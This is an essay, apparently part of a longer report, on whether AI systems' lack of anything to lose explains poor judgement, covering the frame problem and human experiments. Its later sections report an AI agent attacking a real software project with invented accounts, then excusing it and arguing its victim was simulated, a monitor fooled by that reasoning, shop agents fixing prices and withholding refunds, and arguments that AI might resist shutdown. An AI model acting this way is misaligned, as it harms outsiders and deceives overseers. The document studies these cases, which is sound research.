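The last step of the argument, from "nothing matters to a program" to "it cannot work out what is relevant", draws on an old problem in AI that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found in 1969 while studying programs that reason in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has two rules. Painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can infer that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour when an object is moved. A programmer could add a rule for everything that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 500 properties would need almost 50,000 such rules.

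Researchers have more or less solved this technical problem, mainly by letting programs assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise. Philosophers borrowed the name for the much broader question of how any thinker picks out the few facts relevant to what it is doing. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) considers the two only superficially related.

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the broader problem with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that the battery is on, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The designers then build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can label side effects as relevant or irrelevant,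 but it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore until its bomb explodes.

The first robot's only job was to fend for itself, and the battery was its energy supply, so in a loose sense it had a great deal to lose, but that did not help it notice the bomb. A defender of the argument can reply that the robot doesn't produce itself and that its designers gave it the job. Even so, a system can be in danger without being able to tell which facts bear on the danger.

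Relevance also depends on purpose. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write a separate list of relevant facts for each situation, but to recognize the situation, the robot would need to know which features of its surroundings were relevant. Dreyfus, an early critic of rule-based AI, saw an infinite regress here.

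### Relevance in large and small worlds

Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms avoid this regress and algorithms cannot. They call the ability to pick out what matters "relevance realization", a term from John Vervaeke, one of the five authors. They borrow a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, as Jaeger explains in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). It has an astronomical number of possible moves, but the rules determine which are legal in any position. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce and often misleading and nobody has defined the problem.

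According to Jaeger and colleagues, no one can write a complete theory of relevance for such a world, because no one can list in advance everything that might matter, and the things that do matter share no property that a definition could use. Deciding where to search for them is itself a search, which leads back to the regress. Organisms can still find what matters because their goals, possible actions and the opportunities around them keep reshaping one another, within a lifetime and over generations. They conclude that relevance realization is "not completely formalizable" and therefore cannot be algorithmic.

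A year earlier, Jaeger had drawn three contrasts between organisms and algorithms that fit this conclusion. The first is self-production. An organism has at least one goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive, while an algorithm's goals come from people, even when they are as general as completing sentences.

The second contrast is embodiment, which here requires more than sensors and limbs. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but a cell has no such division. Its genes contain the code for enzymes, and the enzymes read and copy the genes. New proteins must then fold into the right shape, which depends on conditions that the whole cell maintains and that no gene specifies. A robot's software doesn't build the robot, so Jaeger argues that installing an AI system in one would not remove this difference.

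His third contrast, between large and small worlds, is the only one of the three that directly concerns what algorithms can do. A system that gets its goals from others and runs on hardware it did not build could still be very good at finding what matters for those goals.

### From "not formalised" to "not computable"

A task is unformalised if nobody has written down exactly what counts as doing it. It is uncomputable, in the usual sense, if it is exactly defined but no program can get every case right. Turing proved this for the task of deciding whether a program will ever stop. An unformalised task can't be uncomputable in this sense, because no definition settles which answers are right. Jaeger and colleagues partly accept this when they write that it no longer makes sense to ask whether organisms are computable. But they also say that no algorithm can do what organisms do, which needs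 a separate argument.

Smith's example of cat photographs shows that a program can handle a task without an exact definition of it. Nobody can define in pixels which pictures show a cat, and new pictures show cats in new positions. Networks recognize them anyway because developers wrote an exact procedure for learning from examples, not a definition of a cat. Jaeger would say that people chose the photographs, the labels and the goal, which keeps the network in a small world. That is true, but it changes the objection from what the program can do to who set its task.

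The regress argument also proves too much, because if every decision about relevance required an earlier one, no organism could make any. Organisms stop the regress with mechanisms that don't decide anything, such as a bacterium's inherited sugar receptors. Jaeger and colleagues call the bacterium's behaviour an "evolved automatism". Training can give a program automatic responses too, and Kiverstein and colleagues describe a simulated bacterium that learned to swim in this way.

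Jaeger and colleagues support their argument with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. If mathematics can't be fully formalized, they ask, is it surprising that the world can't be? The comparison is a good reason for modesty about models, but an incomplete model can still be good enough for its job. Computers forecast the weather well using incomplete models.

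Different methods can produce the same result. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of two ways to sort a list. Bubble sort keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort sorts smaller parts and combines them, and both end with the same sorted list. Competence mostly depends on the result, though consciousness might depend on the method. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can partly imitate relevance realization, but only tests can establish how much of it they can imitate.

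### AI agents and open-ended tasks

In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) built such a test from the theory itself. Their program, R3Con, answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. The model first summarizes what each document contributes to the question. It then rereads every document alongside the summaries of all the others, because something that looked unimportant may now matter. Finally, it designs a table or another structure for the evidence, fills it in and writes code to search it.

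One of the questions was how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, and no single document has the answer. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. In the ship's log, the captain writes that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. On the second reading, the program connected the two and counted the captain among the victims. It found all 13 victims, while nine competing systems got the deaths aboard the ship wrong. On two sets of questions about real documents, it beat the best competitor by 19.88 and 8.42 percentage points.

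So a program with nothing at stake can revise its view of what is relevant as it learns more, which is much of what the theory describes. But a person chose the question, and the answer was somewhere in the documents. In the ACED tests, too, someone had already decided that the goal was to restore the greenhouse's output.

In his Brain Inspired interview in July 2026, Jaeger said there had been "absolutely zero progress" on the frame problem since the 1950s. That claim is no longer credible if he means finding what matters for a given purpose, because an agent that completes a long programming job has to find the few relevant files among thousands. He has a better case if he means choosing the purpose. METR's staff had no use for the AI evaluations that models designed, and people at OpenAI still chose which research ideas to pursue, though the models' lack of practice could explain both.

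### Bodily alarm and the gambling task

The best-known proposal for how having something to lose might help a living agent to judge is the somatic marker hypothesis of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Damasio argues that when a person considers an option, the brain revives bodily feelings that accompanied similar choices in the past. A knot in the stomach can rule out a bad plan before she has reasoned about it, which leaves fewer plans to think through. This would partly answer the frame problem.

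Damasio's evidence came from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower front part of the brain. Many of them kept their intelligence and memory but made ruinous decisions about money and work. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes asking one such patient to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The man listed reasons for and against each date for nearly half an hour, much like Dennett's third robot. When Damasio finally suggested one of the dates, the man agreed at once.

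Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study this problem in the laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing freely among four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
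| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. People with damage to other parts of the brain did much the same. The ventromedial patients kept returning to A and B.

The researchers also measured the electrical conductance of the players' skin, which rises with sweat. After playing for a while, healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck. The ventromedial patients reacted after they won or lost, but not before choosing. In a 1999 study, people with damage to the amygdala, which is important for fear, also chose badly. They did not react even after losing.

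In 1997, the same group stopped the game every so often to ask ten healthy players and six ventromedial patients what they thought was happening. The healthy players showed warning responses, and began to avoid the bad decks, before they could say anything useful about them. By about the 50th card they had a hunch, and by the 80th, seven of the ten could explain which decks were best. Three of the patients could explain it too, but kept choosing badly. This is the most interesting result for claim 4, because the game had corrected those patients' beliefs without changing their choices.

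Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the experiment in 2004 with more detailed questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate what it paid. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices. The earlier questions had apparently been too vague to show this, so there was no need to suppose that players' bodies were responding to something the players did not know. Maia and McClelland also offered another explanation of the patients' behaviour. Decks A and B look best at the start because the heavy losses come later, and the patients may have had trouble changing an early preference. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and ventromedial patients then did about as well as healthy people.

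Other findings make it doubtful that the sweating was a warning. In 2002, Ian Tomb, Marc Hauser and colleagues gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing from those decks. The sweating may reflect how much money the player could win or lose. People whose illness or injury blocks many of the signals between body and brain can also do well at the task. Damasio's theory allows for this, because it says the brain can simulate a bodily feeling without the body. But if a simulated signal is enough, the evidence gives no reason to think that a program couldn't use one. The players were also using play money, so the sweating could not have warned of a real loss.

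### A judge, a surgeon and a frightened witness

In other settings, people try to prevent decision-makers from having a stake in the outcome. In 1927, the US Supreme Court overturned Ed Tumey's conviction for possessing alcohol because the village mayor who tried him earned $12 from the case and would have earned nothing by acquitting him. The mayor had the kind of stake that, according to claim 4, generators lack. A good judge has no stake in the verdict, but she does need Smith's kind of commitment and a higher court that can correct her.

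A surgeon's patient bears nearly all the physical risk of an operation. This doesn't seem to make surgeons careless, and medical ethics discourages them from operating on their own families, where they would have the most to lose. Giving surgeons a larger stake can even harm patients. When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, the safest way for surgeons to protect their reputations was to avoid difficult cases. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that operations shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse.

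A frightened witness has an immediate stake in what is happening. Charles Morgan and colleagues studied about 500 military trainees who went through mock interrogations at a survival school. A day after their release, the trainees tried to pick out the interrogator from a live line-up. About 30% succeeded after an interrogation that involved physical confrontation, compared with 62% after one that did not. The trainees may have recognised through fear that the interrogator mattered, but the fear did not help them remember his face.

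Emotion can also make decisions worse. Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005) gave people 20 chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so betting was always the better choice. Healthy people bet on about 58% of the rounds and became more cautious after losing. People with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet on about 84% and won more money. Patients with the same kind of damage had done worse in the Iowa task, where the tempting decks lost money overall. Alarm improves a decision only if the alarming option is really worse.

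### What a stake adds to correction

Correction and stakes contribute different things to a decision. A precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of a mistake, L is the loss if it happens, and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the man's mole is dangerous, that ignoring a dangerous one would cost him 10,000 hours of life on average, and that seeing a doctor takes three hours. The expected loss is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 hours, so he should go. Correction improves the estimate of p. If better records showed that the chance was only 0.5%, the expected loss would still be 50 hours.

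Correction of that kind gives no information about L. The man knows without being told that his life is worth more than an afternoon, while a chatbot has to get this from its training, its instructions or what he writes. The 9-point penalty for wrong answers supplies L in a factual test, and the preferences in the formula supply it in active inference. An outside source of L is often an advantage. The surgeon should weigh the patient's possible losses and not her own, and the mayor's $12 should not have counted at all.

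The arrangement is weakest when nobody has specified what could be lost. Someone might ask an AI agent to free up space on a computer without mentioning that a folder called "scans_old" holds the only photographs of his late father. People have written a great deal about how they feel about such photographs, so the agent doesn't need a father of its own to handle this well. But it does need to apply that knowledge to the folder without being prompted.

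Having something to lose also gives an agent a reason to check for mistakes before anyone asks. A walker who is afraid of drowning taps the ice with a stick. A generator checks its work only if training or instructions lead it to, although many AI agents now do so routinely. But having something to lose can also discourage checking. A surgeon who fears for her record, for example, has a reason not to find out what happened to her patients.

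## Harm from systems that do not bear the consequences

A surgeon who never learns what happened to a patient still knows that she may have hurt him and could be held responsible. An AI agent that damages something loses nothing, and it often gets no information about the damage. The critique implies that this distance from consequences should make harmful conduct more likely. But an agent may be distant because it doesn't bear the consequences or because it doesn't perceive them, and the best-known experiments on people are about perceiving them.

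### Milgram's distance conditions

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The volunteers used a row of 30 switches marked in 15-volt steps up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Milgram brought the actor closer to the volunteer over four conditions, each with 40 men.

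| Where the victim was | What the volunteer perceived | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| In another room | Pounding on the wall at 300 volts, later silence | 65% |
| In another room | Protests and screams through the wall | 62.5% |
| In the same room | The victim's voice and visible pain | 40% |
| Within reach | The same, while forcing the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |

Obedience fell by more than half from the first condition to the last, although hearing the victim's voice changed the result by only one man in 40. Distance from the act also mattered. When someone else pressed the switches and the volunteer only helped run the memory test, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

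The switches carried the same warnings in all four conditions, and the volunteer had the same things to lose. Only his contact with the victim's suffering changed. The results therefore support the idea that perceiving harm restrains people, but they don't show whether having something to lose does too.

Critics have questioned how many volunteers believed the shocks were real. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that people could work out that a university would not let anyone come to serious harm. In Milgram's follow-up survey, 56% said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed unpublished data in 2020 and found that believers tended to stop earlier than doubters. Volunteers could more easily doubt the pain of a victim behind a wall than one across the table, so disbelief may explain part of the effect of distance.

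Perry also listened to the recordings and found that the experimenter often departed from his script, which makes the exact percentages less reliable. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think people continued because they believed in the scientific project, not because they obeyed blindly. The link between the victim's closeness and people's willingness to stop has more support than Milgram's explanation of it. When Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions in 2014, with 740 participants, closeness still helped to predict who would stop.

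### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave seven of them a hacking exercise. Each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that these actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

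In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when a reviewer pointed out the problem, the agent called it an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainers never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the exercise look impossible within the rules, but the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

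Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run from just before the attack. In long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Another program generated fake website replies, so nothing the agent did reached anyone.

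With about four additions, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when they let it keep working, its attack rate did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Five other models also often continued under conditions where they called the attack harmful, though the gap between their answers and their actions was smaller. For three of the five, the gap shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

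### Why the facts about the victim made no difference

A supporter of claim 4 could argue that Mythos 5 could describe the harm but had no reason to care about it, since it had nothing at stake. But every other model also had nothing at stake, and they behaved very differently. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning for not doing so |
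|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

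The lack of a stake can't explain rates ranging from 0 to 60%. At most, it allows other causes to operate. The last column also shows that the same rate can have different causes, because GPT-5.5 might well attack if attacking were easier. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning in 89% of runs correctly described the results it received as fake.

Another possibility is that Mythos 5 could not tell a test from reality. During the original attack it called its targets "personas", and hacking exercises often contain fictional people. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. The replays are evidence against an honest mistake, but they don't rule it out, because they were simulations and a model that noticed this would have been right to discount the new statements.

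Mythos 5's reasons also look more like excuses than confusion. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in his project, though many human programmers keep such files. 17% included the argument that the maintainer could not be a real stranger because a genuine exercise would never let the model attack one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

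Anthropic found similar reasoning in an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Separate copies of the model that saw the agent's results one at a time, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence but interpreted it differently during a task. In replays of the incident, moderately clearer evidence hardly changed its behaviour, but unambiguous evidence made it stop. In earlier simulations by Anthropic, however, a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real, so confusion about tests does not always lead to worse behaviour.

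The remaining explanation is that training to avoid harm did not carry over to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this training may work better for direct questions. They also suspect that other training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions when these let them finish a task, which is similar to reward hacking. This explanation best fits the gap between the models' answers and their actions. But AISI had no details of the training, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning when it looked for one. Anthropic did find that more alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, reduced such reasoning.

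Consistent with this explanation, Mythos 5 continued its attack in only 3 of 25 replays when the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack. Those three cases are worrying, as Järviniemi and colleagues say, but the prohibition still did far more to stop the attack than 16 statements about the victim. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents that Anthropic studied, also attacked much less often in replays containing clues that the attack was unauthorized. Permission seems to have affected these models' behavior more than harm did. Milgram saw something similar in people. In one variation of his experiment, all 20 volunteers stopped when the experimenter called a halt, even though the victim demanded that the shocks continue.

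### What would separate the explanations

To test whether having something to lose matters, researchers would have to vary how much one model has to lose while keeping its training and instructions the same. If its attack rate fell when it had more to lose, that would support claim 4. Comparing different models can't show this, because they differ in many other ways.

If a model is honestly confused, its internal activity should match what it writes. If the network represented the maintainer as real while the model wrote that he was simulated, the mistake would not be honest. Anthropic analyzed the earlier incident this way and found weak signs of a mismatch in some places.

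To test the training explanation, a developcould train two copies of a model on the same lessons about harming outsiders, one through questions and answers and the other through long tasks in which an outsider is in the way of the agent's goal. If training on questions doesn't carry over to tasks, both copies should give good answers, but only the second should reliably stop before harming an outsider during a task.

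All these experiments are harder to interpret because newer models suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs, but later Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the later models' lower attack rates, while AISI cannot rule out that they were cautious because they recognized the evaluation. Records of ordinary work would be better evidence. Anthropic describes one case outside a test, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, but one case cannot show how often such behavior occurs.

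### Shops and robots run by language models

Businesses offer a more ordinary test, since mistakes there cost somebody money. In 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average and o3-mini with about $900. Only one person tried it, finishing with $844, so the human baseline is weak. Claude's worst run ended below $500. In one run, Claude misunderstood a delivery date, decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

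Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let people talk it into discounts. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800.

The model's lack of any money of its own at risk may not explain these losses, since shop assistants rarely risk their own money either, and newer models did better without gaining a stake. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a later version of the simulation, which covers one year. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it agreed on prices with competitors. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 also justified price-fixing in a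 business test, although it had previously described the practice as unethical.

The first models mostly harmed the owner, while the more capable ones harmed customers and rivals. Having to maximize a balance is a little like having a stake, and here it made the agent's conduct worse. The agent was instructed to maximize only its own account, so its goal didn't include the $3.50 that mattered to the customer.

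The critics have better evidence on competence from tests with robots. In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench, published in late 2025, language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office. Tasks included working out which package was likely to contain butter, delivering it, and noticing that the person who had asked for it had moved. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. The models struggled most with spatial planning and social cues. Newer models may do better, but the gap was much wider than in the vending test, where most of the work was reading and writing.

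### Tests of physical-safety judgement

Jabbour and Janapa Reddi (2024), in *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*, argue that faults such as invented facts become more serious when a generator controls a car or a robot arm, because an error can then injure someone. They describe the risks of purely virtual agents as generally non-physical, which understates the harm bad advice can do. A chatbot that wrongly reassures a man about a dangerous mole can harm him physically. Still, he has a chance to reject the advice, while someone standing next to a robot arm may have no chance to avoid its error.

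Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognize physical danger, using some questions drawn from hospital injury reports. In 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues reported that the best version agreed with human judgements in 84.3% of cases, using written rules that a model had generated from examples, and that models did worse without such rules.

Results are worse in tests where a model has to act. In SafeAgentBench, a simulated household with 750 tasks, the most cautious agent refused only 10% of detailed hazardous instructions. The models could probably have explained many of the dangers if asked, since most chatbots can say why a metal fork doesn't belong in a microwave. If so, this is the same gap between answers and actions that AISI found. A direct test would give the same model each hazard as both a question and a task.

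In 2025, Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues asked several language models to judge commands for a robot. Every model approved at least one command that could do serious harm, and the models tended to accept taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Most people who would refuse that command have never needed a cane, although someone who has fallen over knows in a particular way what it is for. The relevant facts are in many written accounts, including the models' training text, but these models, which are now old, failed to connect them with a simple instruction.

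### When people rely on fluent answers

A generator that controls nothing can still do harm if people act on what it writes. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem whose spreadsheet pointed towards a wrong recommendation. The consultants could avoid the error by reading the accompanying interviews carefully. About 84% of those who worked without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with access to GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had a short training session on using it. Yet graders rated the GPT-4 users' recommendations as better argued, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

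The consultants had experience, bodies and reputations to protect, but these did not prevent errors. Nor did they prevent errors among the 27 radiologists whom Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied in the same year. The radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly. Practice helped them resist bad suggestions, as a supporter of claim 2 would expect, but even the experts followed many of them.

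In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted a language model's answers more when the explanations were longer, even though the answers were no more accurate. Fluent reasoning can also mislead programs. When Anthropic tested an automatic monitor on the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, the monitor missed the upload because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

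An accurate correlation can mislead people in the same way. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, later described how one model contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers noticed the rule in a model simple enough to read, and they did not use the neural network, which was harder to read.

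People can also become less honest when they delegate to a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had a machine report the rolls and chose how far it should favour profit over accuracy, between 12% and 16% were honest. They still received the money, so they still had a stake in the result. Delegating only spared them from telling the lie themselves, much as Milgram's volunteers found it easier to continue when someone else pressed the switches.

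### How much of the harm the critique explains

The critique explains the asthma case well. A system that learned from records mistook the effect of a treatment for an effect of the disease, which is the kind of error claim 2 predicts. But the remedy was to find out what the doctors had done, and a robot that had been on the wards could have made the same mistake if it had not learned this.

It explains much less of what Mythos 5 did. The model said that the attack would hurt someone, so it did not know too little about causes. Mere indifference would probably not have produced so many bad arguments that the victim was imaginary. Mythos 5 recognized the harm but did not act on that knowledge, whereas other models with no more at stake did, at least in tests. Milgram's volunteers also knew what the switches were supposed to do, and their conduct depended heavily on how close the victim was.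 This gives some support to critics who think contact with consequences matters, but an agent could get that contact from better feedback about the people it affects.

Lack of practical experience may explain some of the shops' early losses, but the agent that later refused to pay a refund was competent and had a badly chosen goal. Anyone who defends the critique has to explain why a system with more to gain would have treated the customer better.

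People who rely too much on generators are living agents, with everything the critique says generators lack. Over-reliance is probably the most common harm discussed here, because so many people ask chatbots for advice. The critique is a useful warning to them that a confident answer may have no experience or check behind it. But users can't tell from the critique which answers are wrong, and if they distrusted them all, they would also lose the good ones.

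In AISI's case, the protection came from outside the model. A person read the code and rejected it, and the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents that year had different causes, but the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

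## Whether a body or bodily needs would make AI safer

Monitoring can stop an AI agent from doing harm, but it doesn't change what the agent tries to do. Some researchers think agents would treat people better if they had needs of their own, such as finding energy or protecting a body that can break. Others think the lack of such needs is one of the best features of current AI and want developers to keep it. Both groups accept the second half of claim 4, that today's systems have nothing at stake.

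### Machines without a drive to survive

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a well-known case against fearing AI in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence helps a creature reach its goals but doesn't supply the goals. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, and it gave some social species, including ours, a drive to dominate. AI systems never had to compete for food or mates, so they would have these drives only if people built them in. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and, he says, have no desire to dominate. (Adult males do fight over females, so the example isn't perfect.)

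Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, reaches a similar conclusion from research on artificial life. Developers have mostly treated AI as a way to make tools for people, and tools have no motivations of their own. Harvey therefore argues that the risk comes entirely from the human users, since "the robots could not care less". Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, but Harvey sees much the same indifference as a reason not to fear a robot takeover.

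### Why almost any goal can make survival useful

The usual objection is that a machine can have a reason to stay switched on without any instinct to survive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering a coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so its expected score is 0.9. If it first disables its off switch, it loses 0.02 points for the delay, but its expected score rises to 0.98. A robot that only maximizes its score will disable the switch, even though survival is not part of its goal.

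When Russell raised this in an online debate in 2019, LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, and that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He is right that the fix is easy for a single delivery, since a penalty of more than 0.08 points for touching the switch would be enough.

A job without a natural end is harder. Suppose the robot delivers one coffee a day for ten years, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good before the delivery. It will deliver about 99 coffees on average if it leaves the switch alone, and 3,650 if it disables the switch. The penalty has to be worth about 3,550 coffees, and it also has to apply to every other way of avoiding shutdown, such as hiding or persuading the owner to leave the robot on.

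*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues against building powerful AI agents. A central argument is that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal. Gaining more control over the environment and more knowledge of it are instrumental goals too. The paper also suggests that the "self" an AI preserves could be a set of goals rather than a particular machine. Such an AI might make copies or even improved versions of itself, as long as they shared its goals, and it could do this without a body or any attachment to one.

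Bengio and colleagues don't expect a self-preserving AI to hate anyone. They compare it to an invasive species, which can displace native species without malice because they compete for the same niche. They also think a bargain between people and such an AI might not last, since it would hold only while neither side could be sure of winning a conflict.

The argument shows that an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, but the agent might never act on that reason if its task were short or it had been trained to accept being switched off. Still, LeCun and Zador can't conclude that an agent has no reason to survive just because it has no evolved drive to survive. They also have to address the goals people assign it.

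### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, agrees with LeCun that a system can be intelligent without having drives. He and his colleagues want to build such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals.

Bengio and colleagues identify three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, the ability to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning, while a program that only estimates each side's chance of winning has no preference. By this standard, a text generator isn't goal-directed after pre-training alone, though later training usually makes it so. They argue that removing any one ingredient would prevent most loss-of-control risks. Their design removes preferences and, as an extra precaution, limits the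 system's actions to giving probabilities.

Much of the critique comes close to describing Scientist AI, which learns from records, doesn't act, and has nothing to lose. However, Bengio and colleagues don't think ordinary pre-training is safe, because a network that imitates people may also imitate their self-interest. Scientist AI would therefore keep what people say separate from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The system would record that the company made the statement and separately estimate whether the product is safe.

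A later version of the plan appears in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. "Disinterested" means that developers never adjust the network according to what happened after someone used one of its predictions. Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks this rule if it rewards a system for changing the world in some way. The predictor could then check other systems' plans by comparing the odds of harm if a plan goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't:

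excess risk = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm with the action and p₀ the probability without it. Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the chance of a serious failure at 1% with the patch and 0.1% without it. The excess is −4.61 − (−6.91), or about 2.3. If the operators had set the limit at 1, the surrounding program would block the patch.

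Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster on purpose, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the possible networks would do that, and training wouldn't favour them. The proof doesn't cover accidental errors, misuse, or dangers that the data don't reveal. It also relies on a component that would label every source correctly. They specify what this component must do but don't provide a finished method for building it.

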